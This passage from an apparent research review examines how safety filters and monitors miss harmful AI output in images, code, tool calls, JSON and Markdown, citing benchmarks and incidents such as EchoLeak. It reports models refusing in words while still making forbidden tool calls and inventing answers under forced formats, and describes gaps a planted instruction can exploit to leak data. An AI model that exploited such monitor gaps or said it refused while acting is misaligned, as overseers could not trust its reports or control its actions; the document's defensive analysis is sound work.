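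Spelling mistakes cause many of the failures. A person can recognise a slur with a missing or misshapen letter, but the software passes on the characters it found, and Detoxify may not connect them with the original word. Kumar and colleagues show pictures in which the extracted text scored below 0.1 for toxicity although the word was still obvious to a reader.

Other failures occur even when the software reads every letter correctly. The words "yellow fever" refer to a disease when they appear on a hospital wall, but next to people of a particular ethnic group they can suggest a sexual preference for that group. The extracted text is identical in both cases, so a classifier needs the picture as well to tell them apart.

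The same problem is worse for instructions. The assembly sheet for a bookcase may contain only part numbers, quantities and arrows. Text recognition would return a list of letters and numbers, and no text classifier could tell from that list that the sheet explains how to build a bookcase. Converting pictures to text can help a filter, but for diagrams the filter also has to understand how the words relate to the drawing.

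### Changing the generator instead

Filters are of little use on an open model, because anyone who runs it can remove them. Kumar and colleagues therefore tried three existing methods that alter the model itself. AURA finds the neurons that are most active when a model produces toxic language and dampens them. Safe-CLIP retrains the text encoder so that it encodes unsafe prompts the same way as similar safe ones. ESD retrains the image generator to steer away from a chosen concept.

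The team measured how closely the characters in the picture matched the word in the prompt, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. A good method would lower the score for offensive words without changing the score for harmless ones. The last row shows a fourth method, which the team designed itself.

| Method | Harmless words, before and after | Offensive words, before and after |
|---|---|---|
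| AURA | 90.0 → 57.7 | 92.6 → 55.7 |
| Safe-CLIP | 90.0 → 65.8 | 93.0 → 60.1 |
| ESD | 33.2 → 28.2 | 31.5 → 27.8 |
| The team's own method | 90.0 → 60.0 | 92.6 → 69.1 |

AURA and Safe-CLIP damaged harmless words nearly as much as offensive ones. ESD had little effect, but the team had to run it on an older version of Stable Diffusion that could hardly render text even without ESD.

The damage probably occurs because slurs and harmless words are made of the same letters. These methods were designed to suppress a kind of scene or language, but here they must suppress spelling, a skill the model uses for every word. Weakening that skill for one word tends to weaken it for others.

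Kumar and colleagues' own method retrains the text encoder to treat each offensive word as a harmless one that resembles it. They report that this reduced offensive text more than twice as much as harmless text, but the result depends on the measure. They counted how many letters someone would have to change to turn the closest-matching part of the drawn text into the requested word. This count rose by 0.75 for harmless words and 2.05 for offensive ones. On the scale in the table, though, harmless words lost 30 points and offensive words about 23. The team prefers the letter count for long outputs because image models often add text that nobody asked for, which lowers a score even when the requested word is there. Still, the two measures disagree about which kind of text suffered more, so the evidence that the method spares harmless text is fairly weak.

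Methods of this type would do little about written instructions, because most of the words in a dangerous recipe also appear in harmless ones, so there is no list of words to replace.

Researchers have also obtained forbidden text from commercial image models, as *TYPO* (2026) reports.

### OpenAI's first tests

OpenAI's new image generator launched in March 2025 with more protection than the open models in ToxicBench. OpenAI warned that without safety controls the generator could "provide schematics and instructions for making weapons". As well as blocking prompts, the company checked each finished picture with a reasoning model that takes in both text and images. Such a model can read words in a picture, so instructions drawn by this product were always at least partly monitored.

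The evidence that the controls worked on such instructions is weak, because OpenAI's test included few examples of them. OpenAI hired outside testers and turned their conversations into an automated test with 1,266 examples of violent, abusive or hateful imagery and 364 of erotic content, but only 25 of instructions for illicit activities. The filters scored 0.999 on those 25, where 1 would mean no forbidden output.

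A second set, which OpenAI generated automatically, had 309 examples of illicit instructions. The filters scored 0.972 on it, or about nine failures. Adding ChatGPT's own refusals raised the score only to 0.977, so most of the protection came from the filters. The refusals also lowered the score for answering acceptable requests from 0.974 to 0.948. Neither test separated written instructions from other forbidden images, so the results can't show whether the monitor read text well.

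### Two modes, two patterns of failure

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) gives much more detail on how each layer performed. OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images across all its policy categories. A grading model judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus to decide whether the picture broke the rules. OpenAI then worked out which of the forbidden pictures each filter would have caught.

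It did this for both the ordinary instant mode and thinking mode, which uses reasoning and web search. The percentages for each filter are shares of the forbidden images.

| Result | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Forbidden images among them | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the check on the picture | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the check on the prompt | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
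| Caught by the prompt check alone | 60 (8.8%) | 49 (10.6%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe outcomes, as a share of all images | 99.1% | 99.2% |

Thinking mode produced far fewer forbidden images than instant mode. OpenAI says this is because the thinking model was trained to turn a forbidden request into a safe one and draw that instead. The first run in thinking mode produced too few forbidden images to measure the filters, so OpenAI ran the same prompts again to collect more. The company stresses that the lower number does not mean instant mode is unsafe, since the filters catch most of that mode's mistakes.

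This explains the number of forbidden images, but it doesn't directly explain why the filters caught a smaller share of them in thinking mode. One plausible reason is that the thinking model had already dealt with the blatant requests, leaving borderline images that are harder for any filter to catch. The prompt check's catch rate fell the most, from 77% to 48%. This would be expected if the prompts behind the remaining images looked fairly innocent, or if more of the harmful content entered after the prompt. The published figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

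Thinking mode and instant mode each let through a forbidden image in a little under 1% of attempts, but thinking mode relies more on the model's own judgement about what to draw. When that judgement fails, the filters miss one image in eight in thinking mode, compared with about one in 25 in instant mode. If a future version learns to express something harmful in a way that its training didn't teach it to recognise, a provider would want to know how often the filters miss such images, as well as the overall rate.

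The figures combine every kind of forbidden image, including violence and sexual content, so they are good evidence about the whole system but weak evidence about text in images.

### A biology policy for pictures

OpenAI looked most closely at the information images convey in biology. After the expert assessed the infographics, OpenAI chose safeguards suited to a model with high capability in biology. If the monitor that applies the image-specific policy flags an uploaded or finished image, generation stops.

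OpenAI tested the monitor on a set of 772 images in this risk category and found recall and precision comparable to those of its similar live monitors for text. Recall is the share of forbidden images that the monitor catches, and precision is the share of flagged images that are forbidden.

Comparing forms of output is more informative than scoring pictures alone, because it shows whether a user gains anything by asking for a picture. The test was also reasonably large. If the monitor caught 95% of 772 forbidden images, the margin of error would be only about 1.5 percentage points in either direction.

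However, OpenAI did not publish recall or precision for either form, so "comparable" could mean that both monitors are excellent or that both have the same weakness. Precision also depends on the harmless images in the test, which OpenAI doesn't describe. Dangerous diagrams are harder to distinguish from textbook biology diagrams than from holiday photographs.

### Language-model exams in picture form

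In April 2026, OpenAI argued that it could set aside the risks of cybersecurity misuse and AI self-improvement without testing for them. For Images 2.5 in September, it kept its argument about self-improvement but tested for cybersecurity and biology risks.

The two new image models, Sunburst and Flare, stayed below the thresholds for high capability when they had to draw their answers. OpenAI didn't publish the scores, so it is unclear how close they came.

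Grading the answers a model draws in images is a better way to assess a new skill than reasoning from the intended use of image models. It measures what a reader could learn from the image, and it uses questions whose difficulty OpenAI already knows from language models. A developer could use the same approach for speech or any other output that can contain an answer.

A low score is harder to interpret. The model may lack the knowledge to answer, it may reason poorly when it has to draw its working, or it may reach the right answer but draw it illegibly. Grading the working separately, or adding a legibility test like the bread recipe, would help show which of these is the cause.

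The test also covers the image model on its own. In a product like thinking mode, the reasoning model can work out the content and the image model only has to draw it, so the result isn't an upper limit on what the whole product could put in a picture.

### Wrongdoing is harder to filter than nudity

OpenAI also broke down its general safety results for Images 2.5 by policy area. Both new models had their highest failure rate in the area covering violent and nonviolent wrongdoing, which probably includes most written instructions for crimes. Among prompts designed to produce such images, 2.86% resulted in a forbidden image reaching the user with Sunburst and 3.27% with Flare. For sexual content, the rates were 0.52% and 1.04%.

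The filters explain most of this difference. With Sunburst, they blocked 89.1% of the sexual prompts and let through 0.52%, so they stopped more than 99% of the forbidden outputs the system would otherwise have shown. For wrongdoing, they blocked 10.2% and let through 2.86%, so they stopped about 78%.

These percentages reflect small counts. They fit a set of 245 wrongdoing prompts, which would mean seven forbidden pictures with Sunburst, eight with Flare and six with the older Images 2.0. OpenAI found no significant difference between the models on this measure, and one or two extra pictures are no reason to think the filters got worse. The contrast with sexual content is much too large to be due to chance.

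OpenAI does not say how many of the wrongdoing prompts asked for text, so this doesn't measure drawn instructions specifically. But we would expect this pattern if the filters are better at recognising scenes than at judging information. Nudity is visible in the picture, whereas judging whether a diagram would help a burglar requires reading and understanding it, and some knowledge of locks.

### New formats in Images 2.6

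OpenAI released Images 2.6 on 4 November 2026, eight weeks after Images 2.5. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a system card for it covering capabilities, safety evaluations, safeguards and provenance. According to *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), users can now make animated GIFs, and people create four billion images a week with OpenAI's products.

At that volume, false alarms limit how strict a filter can be. A filter that blocked one in a thousand harmless pictures would block about four million a week. Posters, menus, lecture slides and safety notices all contain text, and many contain instructions, so a rule that blocked any picture with a lot of writing would be useless.

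The new formats also change how pictures need to be checked. A GIF is a sequence of images, so a monitor that reads only one frame misses the rest. TrustList's *GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst* (2026) adds that the developer version can return SVG files. An SVG file contains written instructions that software turns into a picture, so a filter built for pixels can't inspect it until a program has drawn it.

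## Code and tool calls

Code in general causes the same problem for filters as SVG files do. A paragraph or photograph contains its message when it leaves the model, but a program may not produce its message until someone runs it. A filter that reads the source code therefore examines only text, while the harm may depend on what the code does when it runs.

### Text for people inside the program

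*Think Before You Code* (Tan, Wang and Tan, 2026) describes code as having two channels. The algorithmic channel determines what the program does, while people read the natural-language channel, which includes comments and the names of functions and variables. The malware scanner in the worked matrix above would pass a harmless program whose comments contained forbidden instructions. The provider can close this gap fairly easily by also sending the file to its text filter.

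The usual tests of coding models also don't check the natural-language channel, because they run the program and check whether its answers are right, and variable names don't affect the answers. Tan and colleagues took two standard sets of coding problems and added an instruction to rename a parameter to an offensive word. Earlier research had found that most coding models copy such a word into the program without a warning.

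The team's remedy makes the model write a safety audit and a review of the task before it writes any code. This raised the average score of each of six models by a factor of between 1.32 and 3.42, on a scale that combines correctness, clean wording and warnings. Some of that gain may come from how the score works. Correct code without the offensive word earns 2.5 points, or 4 if the model also warns the user. A model that already left the word out could gain 60% just by adding a warning, which the required audit makes more likely.

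### Content that appears when the program runs

A text filter can scan the comments in a code file, but not content stored elsewhere. For example, a user might ask for a program that downloads a recipe from a website and prints it. The source code contains a web address and a few commands, but no recipe. If the site's owner changes the page, the same program will print something else.

*Scam2Prompt* (2025) examines malicious code that models write in response to ordinary requests from developers. It considers Guardrails AI, a widely used collection of filters, as a possible defence. The relevant checks cover text patterns, web addresses, the structure of database queries and content that is unsafe for a browser. None targets malicious behaviour in valid code that fetches what it needs from an outside address. This finding concerns what the checks are designed to detect and doesn't include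 a failure rate.

### Rice's theorem

A better filter might try to work out what a program will do, but Rice's theorem, published in 1953, limits how far this can go. If some programs have a certain property in what they do and others lack it, no general procedure can always determine correctly whether an arbitrary program has it. The theorem does not apply to how a program is written. For example, a filter can easily check whether the source contains the word "sugar".

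Suppose a perfect filter could determine whether any program will ever print a certain bread recipe. For any program $P$, we can write a new program that runs $P$, discards its output, and then prints the recipe. The new program prints the recipe exactly when $P$ finishes, so the filter could be used to determine whether $P$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program, so the perfect filter cannot exist.

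In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov and colleagues (2023) applied the theorem to filters for language models. They concluded that identifying programs that could act as malware, which a provider may want to block, is undecidable, meaning that no procedure always gives the right answer. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) connects their result to a broader theorem about when a filter on a model's outputs can be exact.

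Glukhov and colleagues also point out that the theorem concerns Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real computer has finite memory, so in principle someone could check every state it might enter. In practice this is hopeless for most programs, because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Rice's theorem implies that a general code filter will make mistakes, but we need measurements to know how many. A filter can still be right about nearly all the programs people ask for. It can also avoid missing any harmful program by blocking every program it can't verify, but then it will block many harmless ones. Or the provider can accept only programs in a simple language for which a filter can always answer the question.

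### Running the program first

The filter can also run the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can't affect anything else, and inspect its output. The theorem doesn't prevent this, because the filter needs to know only what the program does with a particular input in, say, its first ten seconds. For the recipe program, a sandbox with internet access would show the filter the page as it is today.

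The result of a test run covers only that run. Ordinary programs behave differently depending on the date, the user's files and the data they receive, and a tester can try only a few of the possible combinations.

Security tests of AI-written code have a similar limit. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) examines two benchmarks that run such code and test it for known weaknesses. One of them, BaxBench, runs one to four security tests per scenario and covers 13 types of weakness. A program with some other weakness can still pass. The tests also fail some correct programs, for instance when a test uses a five-character password and the program requires a longer one.

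In two tasks from the other benchmark, DualGauge, the code did not run under the test, so the judge read it instead and passed it on every security test. A provider that relies on a sandbox would need to record such a program as unchecked, since nobody has seen it run.

These benchmarks test for accidental weaknesses, so they don't measure how often a sandbox would miss restricted content. They do show how much the results depend on which runs the tester chooses.

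### Code that draws

Drawing code is one of the easier cases to check, because a filter can usually render the code and examine the image. A filter that reads only the source has to work out what a list of shapes and coordinates will look like, which has been difficult for language models.

*Can Large Language Models Understand Symbolic Graphics Programs?* (2024) tested models on 1,000 SVG programs, each of which drew a handwritten-style digit. The models had to name the digit from the source code alone. GPT-4o did only slightly better than the 10% expected from guessing, although people can easily recognise the drawn digits. The programs contained no labels or other words to help, which makes this a hard test. GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and current models may do much better.

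*Do You See Me* (2025) had models answer questions about a picture, write SVG code to reproduce it, and then answer the same questions from that code alone. GPT-4o's accuracy at recognising a shape despite changes in its appearance fell from 83% to 33%, and Claude 3.5's accuracy at picking out a figure from its background fell from 56% to 11%. The models' SVG copies were often wrong, so the test can't show whether the drops came from misreading the code or from copying the picture badly.

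*SVGenius* (2025) tested 22 models on 2,377 questions about understanding, editing and generating SVG files. All of them did worse as the drawings became more complex, and more complex drawings also have more room for information.

Models can learn to draw through code without any work on image generation. *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's skill at this was strongly correlated with its general coding ability. Training a model to write better software may therefore also make it better at drawing diagrams. As with legible lettering, no launch would prompt a review of the improvement.

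Other work routinely turns the code into an image before judging it. To rate the quality of drawings, *SVG-Score* (2026) converts each SVG file to a 448 by 448 pixel image on a white background and gives it to models that can analyse images. A safety filter could do the same, but it would need a larger image to read a page of text, because a line of 80 characters in an image 448 pixels wide has fewer than six pixels of width per character.

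*SVG-Score* also gives the lowest score to files that fail to produce a picture. A safety filter needs a similar rule, because it can't check a picture it couldn't draw. Web pages are harder to check because they can change when the user clicks a button or new data arrives, and a single screenshot shows only one version.

None of these studies tested a safety filter, so we don't know what share of forbidden drawings a filter would miss if it read only the code.

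### Requests for insecure code

More direct evidence exists on filters that check requests for code. *Code as a Weapon* (2026) warns that tests often mix requests to write malicious code with requests to explain it. A model may refuse to write a keylogger, a program that secretly records what someone types, but agree to explain how keyloggers work. Another model may do the opposite, and a single refusal rate for "malicious code" can't distinguish the two. Results for filters also need to separate these kinds of request.

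In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters (researchers often call them guards) from companies including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon. They extracted rules from more than 150 policy documents and had models with little or no safety training write examples that broke each rule. They then made a harmless version of each example, changing as little as possible. A guard has to flag the original but not the harmless version.

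The part on code covers insecure code and biased code, which treats groups of people unfairly. A separate part on cybersecurity includes requests for malware. The table gives the share of forbidden requests that some of the guards caught.

| Guard | Biased code | Insecure code | Malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's multimodal moderation model | 0.6% | 0.0% | 64.3% |
| Microsoft's Azure Content Safety | 0.4% | 0.0% | 11.8% |
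| Meta's LlamaGuard 3 (8B) | 11.6% | 6.0% | 71.4% |
| Meta's LlamaGuard 4 | 9.7% | 30.5% | 63.1% |
| WildGuard | 88.1% | 11.4% | 79.8% |
| NVIDIA's Aegis Defensive | 87.9% | 19.6% | 78.4% |
| IBM's Granite Guardian (3B) | 78.4% | 43.3% | 83.1% |

Six of the 19 guards caught none of the requests for insecure code. Besides the two in the table, these were an older OpenAI model, two versions of Google's ShieldGemma, and MDJudge 1. A small version of LlamaGuard 3 caught the most, 45.8%, but it also flagged 45.5% of the harmless requests, so it did no better than chance. Granite Guardian (3B) was much more useful, since it caught nearly as many and flagged only 6.5% of the harmless requests.

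The guards in this test saw only the user's request, not the program, so their failure to flag requests for insecure code doesn't show that filters can't understand code. Most of them also did far better on requests for malware. A more likely explanation is that their developers didn't train them to look for insecure code, and a request for it can look much like any other programming request. The test therefore shows a gap in the kinds of harm the guards cover, which would exist even if models could write only prose.

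Kang and colleagues also tested the guards with the model's reply included in the input. Of the 13 guards that had caught at least some requests, eight improved on a measure that combines missed requests with false alarms. LlamaGuard 4 caught 56.4% of requests, up from 30.5%, but its false alarms rose from 4.9% to 28.3%. Granite Guardian (3B) caught half as many requests as before. The other six guards again caught nothing.

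Filters on more recent models can make the opposite mistake and block legitimate work. For *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each of six models at coding tasks. Some of Claude Fable 5's attempts failed because Anthropic's content-safety system rejected them. A provider that makes its filters stricter in response to results like those in *POLY-GUARD* may block people who are trying to write secure software.

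### Refusing in words while making the call

A tool call takes effect as soon as the system executes it, so a filter that reads the model's final message is too late to stop it. Cartagena and Teixeira observed models making forbidden calls and then refusing, and measured how often the models' words didn't match their actions.

The GAP benchmark covers six regulated domains: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. Each domain has seven harmful scenarios and two legitimate ones. The researchers ran every scenario with three system prompts (standing instructions from the developer): a neutral one, one instructing the model to check that each action is authorised, and one encouraging it to use tools. They also varied the wording of the request and the monitoring of the tools, and ran each combination three times on each of six models. After removing 76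 errors, they had 17,420 data points.

They scored each run, $x$, in two ways. Let $F(x)$ be the set of forbidden tool calls the model attempted. The run is TC-safe (safe in its tool calls) if this set is empty:

$$\text{TC-safe}(x) \iff F(x) = \emptyset.$$

It is T-safe (safe in its text) if the final message contains a refusal and none of the personal data that the researchers had planted in the tools. A run counts as a GAP if the text is safe but the tool calls are not:

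$$\text{GAP}(x) \iff \text{T-safe}(x) \text{ and not } \text{TC-safe}(x).$$

If the model attempts a forbidden call and the personal data appears in its final message, the run counts as a LEAK instead.

A GAP rate of zero does not show that a model is safe. A model that never refuses and makes every forbidden call would also score zero, because its text and tool calls would be consistent. The results with the tool-encouraging prompt show how misleading the rate can be on its own. The percentages are shares of runs in the harmful scenarios.

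| Model | Attempted a forbidden call | GAP | LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26% | 4% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 50% | 1% | 23% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 75% | 9% | 48% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 76% | 8% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84% | 28% | 54% |
| GLM-4.7 | 85% | 8% | 62% |

DeepSeek had the lowest GAP rate but attempted a forbidden tool call in half its runs. It rarely refused in words, so its actions had few refusals to contradict. GPT-5.2 had the highest GAP rate partly because it refused in over a third of its runs. Of those 266 refusals, 211 came with a forbidden call.

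The prompt asking for an authorisation check helped all six models. Of the 219 GAP cases that remained, 167 involved one forbidden call and 52 involved two. Almost half of the 219 came from the legal domain, where talk of privilege and confidentiality often led models to refuse in words.

These cases are harder to interpret because tool calls come before the final message. A model may have fetched a record and then refused to pass it on because it was confidential. That is better than giving the record to the user, but the request has already reached the database. If the call had deleted the record or sent it to someone else, a later refusal would not have undone the action.

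A filter that checked only text would have missed the restricted data in some GPT-5.2 runs. The model replaced sensitive details with redaction markers in its text but included the real values, including social security numbers, in the arguments of its tool calls.

The comparison between models is less certain. With the neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used no tools in 74% of the harmful scenarios. In runs with at least one tool call, the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude's advantage comes mainly from avoiding tools, not from better judgement. But making no call is often the right response to a harmful request, so excluding runs without calls also excludes many of a careful model's successes. The benchmark can't distinguish caution from a general reluctance to use tools.

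Checks on the calls themselves worked better than the refusals. When the researchers blocked forbidden calls and removed personal data from the tools' replies, LEAK rates with the neutral prompt fell by 6 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers detected no change in how often the models attempted forbidden calls, although the experiment could have missed a change of less than about 10 points. These models are well behind the current frontier, so the exact rates probably don't apply to current frontier models.

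### The same action in four forms

Tool calls come in different formats, which is a problem for the guards that check them. Most benchmarks present each call as a JSON record, with the tool's name and settings in separate fields, but coding agents often write a line of Python or a shell command, which the guard receives as a single string.

Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, tested whether this matters. They took recorded steps from two benchmarks. In AgentDojo, text planted in an agent's data is meant to redirect the agent, and in AgentHarm the user asks for something harmful. They rewrote each action as Python and as a shell command, leaving the user's request and the history unchanged. A hotel booking might become a Python function call with the hotel's name in brackets, or a shell command followed by the name.

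A program did the rewriting, and another step converted each result back to check that it matched the original exactly. The action and its label as safe or unsafe were therefore the same in every form. To allow for random variation, the researchers also made changes that should have no effect, such as adding a space at the end.

They ran eleven guards on these steps. Some were general-purpose language models instructed to act as guards, and five were smaller models their developers had trained to monitor agents. The table shows results for AgentDojo. The last two columns give the percentage-point change when the action was a shell command instead of JSON.

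| Guard | Harmless actions blocked in JSON | Change in harmless actions blocked | Change in harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Four of the five specialised guards wrongly blocked many more harmless actions. The Python form had a smaller effect on the same four, adding 5 to 19 points. Neither form changed any error rate by more than 3.4 points on either benchmark for the two frontier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

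The guards' main failure was blocking too many harmless actions. If filters lag behind new output forms in a way that leaves some output unmonitored, we would expect the guards to miss more harmful actions when the form changes. None of the guards in the table did so on AgentDojo. Three of the specialised guards caught at least 6 points more, but this does not show that they were better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones. TS-Guard caught 6.6 points more harmful actions but also blocked 21.2 points more harmless ones, so its overall accuracy fell. The frontier models had no serious difficulty with the new forms. These results are evidence against assuming that every unfamiliar form lets harmful content through.

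Over-blocking could still weaken protection. An operator may loosen or switch off a guard that blocks 29% of an agent's harmless commands, as TS-Guard did. The experiment didn't test how operators respond.

The researchers also described each action in an ordinary sentence, and this fourth form came closer to an unmonitored channel. Seven guards could read the sentence, and their decisions barely changed. The other four accept only a record with a tool name and settings, so they rejected the sentence with an error before judging it. If the software around the guard treats that error as permission to continue, the action goes unchecked. Agents don't normally carry out actions by describing them in prose, so this matters less in practice than the shell results.

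The study also found that some guards judge an action partly by the agent's explanation of it. Removing the explanation lowered the share of harmless actions that Claude Sonnet 5 wrongly blocked on AgentDojo by 3.2 points. The explanations there tended to repeat the planted instruction. On AgentHarm, when Gemini couldn't see the user's request, removing the explanation lowered the share of harmful actions it caught by 4.4 points.

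The comparison is limited because three of the specialised guards normally judge whole plans or sequences of actions, and they performed poorly here even with JSON. StepGuard's training used pairs of different actions in the same situation, which may have helped it, but five guards are too few to know. The experiment also used only one style of Python and one style of shell command.

A parser of about forty lines removed the effect completely for these rewritten actions by converting each one back to JSON before it reached the guard. This worked because every rewritten action contained a single call with its settings written out in full. When an agent writes its own program, the number and choice of calls may depend on data the program receives while running, in which case the parser can't list them beforehand.

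## Structured data, markup and sequences

JSON is well suited to automatic checks because every value has a label and a known type. But a strict format can leave a model no way to refuse, and a program may act on a record or web address before anyone reads it.

The recipient depends on the kind of output. When a developer makes a model fill in a form, or a design tool produces a DNA sequence, the content goes to the user who asked for it. A link or image address can send a user's data to a third party. Numbers that one model generates can pass a trait to another model that trains on them.

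### Forms with no room for a refusal

Developers often need a model's answer as a JSON record that their program can use. They write a schema, which lists the fields and the values each one may hold. For example, a field for the mood of a customer review might allow only "positive", "negative" or "mixed".

To guarantee a valid record, a provider can use constrained decoding. A language model writes one token at a time, usually a word or part of a word, after giving every token in its vocabulary a probability. The constrained decoder works out which tokens the schema allows next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If $p(t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$, and $m(t)$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, the system picks token $t$ with probability

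$$p'(t) = \frac{m(t)\,p(t)}{\sum_s m(s)\,p(s)},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

Suppose a model gives 98% probability to tokens that would begin a refusal such as "I can't help with that", and 2% to the curly bracket that opens a JSON record. If the schema allows only the bracket, its probability rises to 100%. The schema also restricts every later token, so the model can't refuse in prose, however strongly its training favours refusal.

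*JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) tested six constrained decoding systems on thousands of real schemas. OpenAI's and Google's systems handled fewer schemas than the open-source ones, but their output nearly always followed the schemas they accepted.

That guarantee covers only the form of the record. Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, ran five small open models on 14 tasks. Constrained decoding raised the share of records that fitted the schema to 100% for every model, from between 79% and 100% without it. Even so, one model wrote an email whose body was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5.", and another made only one of the two tool calls a task required. A format check like the one in the worked matrix would pass both outputs.

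*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) provides the best evidence on what models do when an output format doesn't allow an honest answer. Usman showed 13 models social media posts with counts of likes and replies but no text from the replies, and asked how people had reacted. This information was not enough to tell, so any definite answer was invented. Each model answered in prose, in a JSON record that allowed "insufficient evidence", and in a JSON record that required a definite answer. The table gives the share of trials in which the model invented a reaction.

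| Model | Prose | JSON with an "insufficient evidence" option | JSON with required answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 9% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Gemma 4 e4B | 65% | 92% | 100% |
| Seven other open models | 82–100% | 98–100% | 100% |

GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in prose, but it always did when the form allowed no other answer. Most of the other models are weaker evidence about the effect of format. Eight of the nine open models already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so required fields could not raise the rate much.

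Haiku scored 0% because it refused in prose instead of returning the requested JSON in all 40 trials. Opus did the same in 39 of 53. Both could do this because Usman asked them for JSON without enforcing it. Under constrained decoding, neither could have refused in prose.

Usman did enforce the schema on some open models. The five that gave usable results invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials, whether or not the schema offered "insufficient evidence". They occasionally chose that option for a field about how controversial the post was, but never for the fields about what people had said or felt. Usman concludes that they could produce the option but wouldn't use it when that meant not giving an answer. But these five models usually invented reactions in prose as well, so their results don't show what happens when constrained decoding blocks a model that would have refused.

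Telling models not to infer people's feelings did not reliably prevent inventions when the models had to fill in required fields. In an earlier version of the task, the instruction had cut inventions in prose from 39% to 4%. With required fields, it made no difference to four of the six models Usman tried, including GPT-5.5. It worked completely on Phi-4, which left every field empty. Each model had only ten trials, but a developer who relies on such an instruction should test it again after switching to JSON.

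*PhantomFill* tests fabrication, and inventing the mood of a crowd does not reveal restricted content. Other researchers have shown that forced formats can also weaken refusals of harmful requests.

A second set of trials suggests how a schema can let a model decline to answer. Usman gave four models 20 customer-support tickets for phone calls that nobody had transcribed. The form required the customer's mood, chosen from a fixed list, and a quotation from the call. GPT-5.5 invented a mood all 20 times but never invented a quotation. The quotation field accepted free text, so the model could write that no quotation was available.

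Usman recommends adding an "insufficient evidence" value to every required field that has a fixed list of options. For restricted content, a developer could add "declined" in the same way. The developer would have to check that the model uses it, since Sonnet and all the open models mostly ignored "insufficient evidence" on the social media posts.

A free-text field also lets a model decline, but a text filter then needs to read it.

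Opus handled the support tickets differently, returning a valid JSON record of its own design with a status and a reason for not answering. Constrained decoding would block that record unless the developer's schema allowed it as an alternative.

### Markup that another program acts on

Chat assistants usually format their answers in Markdown, which is plain text with marks that a program turns into headings, links, pictures and blocks of code. The filter and the user's app may interpret those marks differently. For example, three backticks can open or close a block of code. If a model puts its whole answer in one block and includes a code example inside it, the backticks that end the example can close the outer block early.

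In *LatentMD*, Lee and Kang (2026) tested nine models on prompts that asked for documents containing code. In 38% of complete answers to the main set of prompts, the content passed basic checks but the marks around the code were faulty. A third of those prompts told the model to put its whole answer in a code block, which made errors much more likely. With no instruction either way, about half the answers still had faulty marks. JSON did well in a separate test, probably because it uses different characters to open and close a section. Lee and Kang didn't test safety filters, but a filter that treats code differently from prose could apply the wrong check to part of an answer with faulty marks.

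Links and pictures carry a more serious risk because an app may respond to them by contacting another computer. Markdown identifies a picture by its web address. To display the picture, the user's browser requests the file from the server at that address, and the server receives the whole address.

A web address can contain information as well as a destination, often for good reason. OpenAI's *ChatGPT generated links* gives the example of a car search link that includes the user's location, London, which the search company then receives. The user may be happy to share that, but if a planted instruction has redirected the assistant, the address could instead contain something from the user's email.

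Hiding a secret in the address of a picture or link is close to Lampson's original problem, because the address, like the service's bill, is a legitimate output whose contents can reveal the secret to a third party. In *How Microsoft defends against indirect prompt injection attacks*, Microsoft (2025) explains that a picture can leak data without any action by the user, but a link does so only if the user clicks it.

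A filter that checks only for forbidden content is unsuitable here, because text that is harmless in a reply to the user can be a leak in a request to an untrusted server.

In June 2025, Microsoft disclosed a flaw of this type, known as EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's emails and documents. According to Microsoft's one-line description, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the flaw let an unauthorised attacker "disclose information over a network".

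*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the Copilot leak to a combination of ordinary features. An outsider could send an email, Copilot could read both that email and the company's files, Copilot followed instructions in the text it retrieved, and the system could make an outgoing request. Microsoft rated the severity 9.3 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both records describe an attack that needed no action from the user.

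Microsoft classifies the flaw as a failure to clean up "output used by a downstream component", and GCVE lists the same classification. Under that classification, the fault lies where one program's output becomes another's input.

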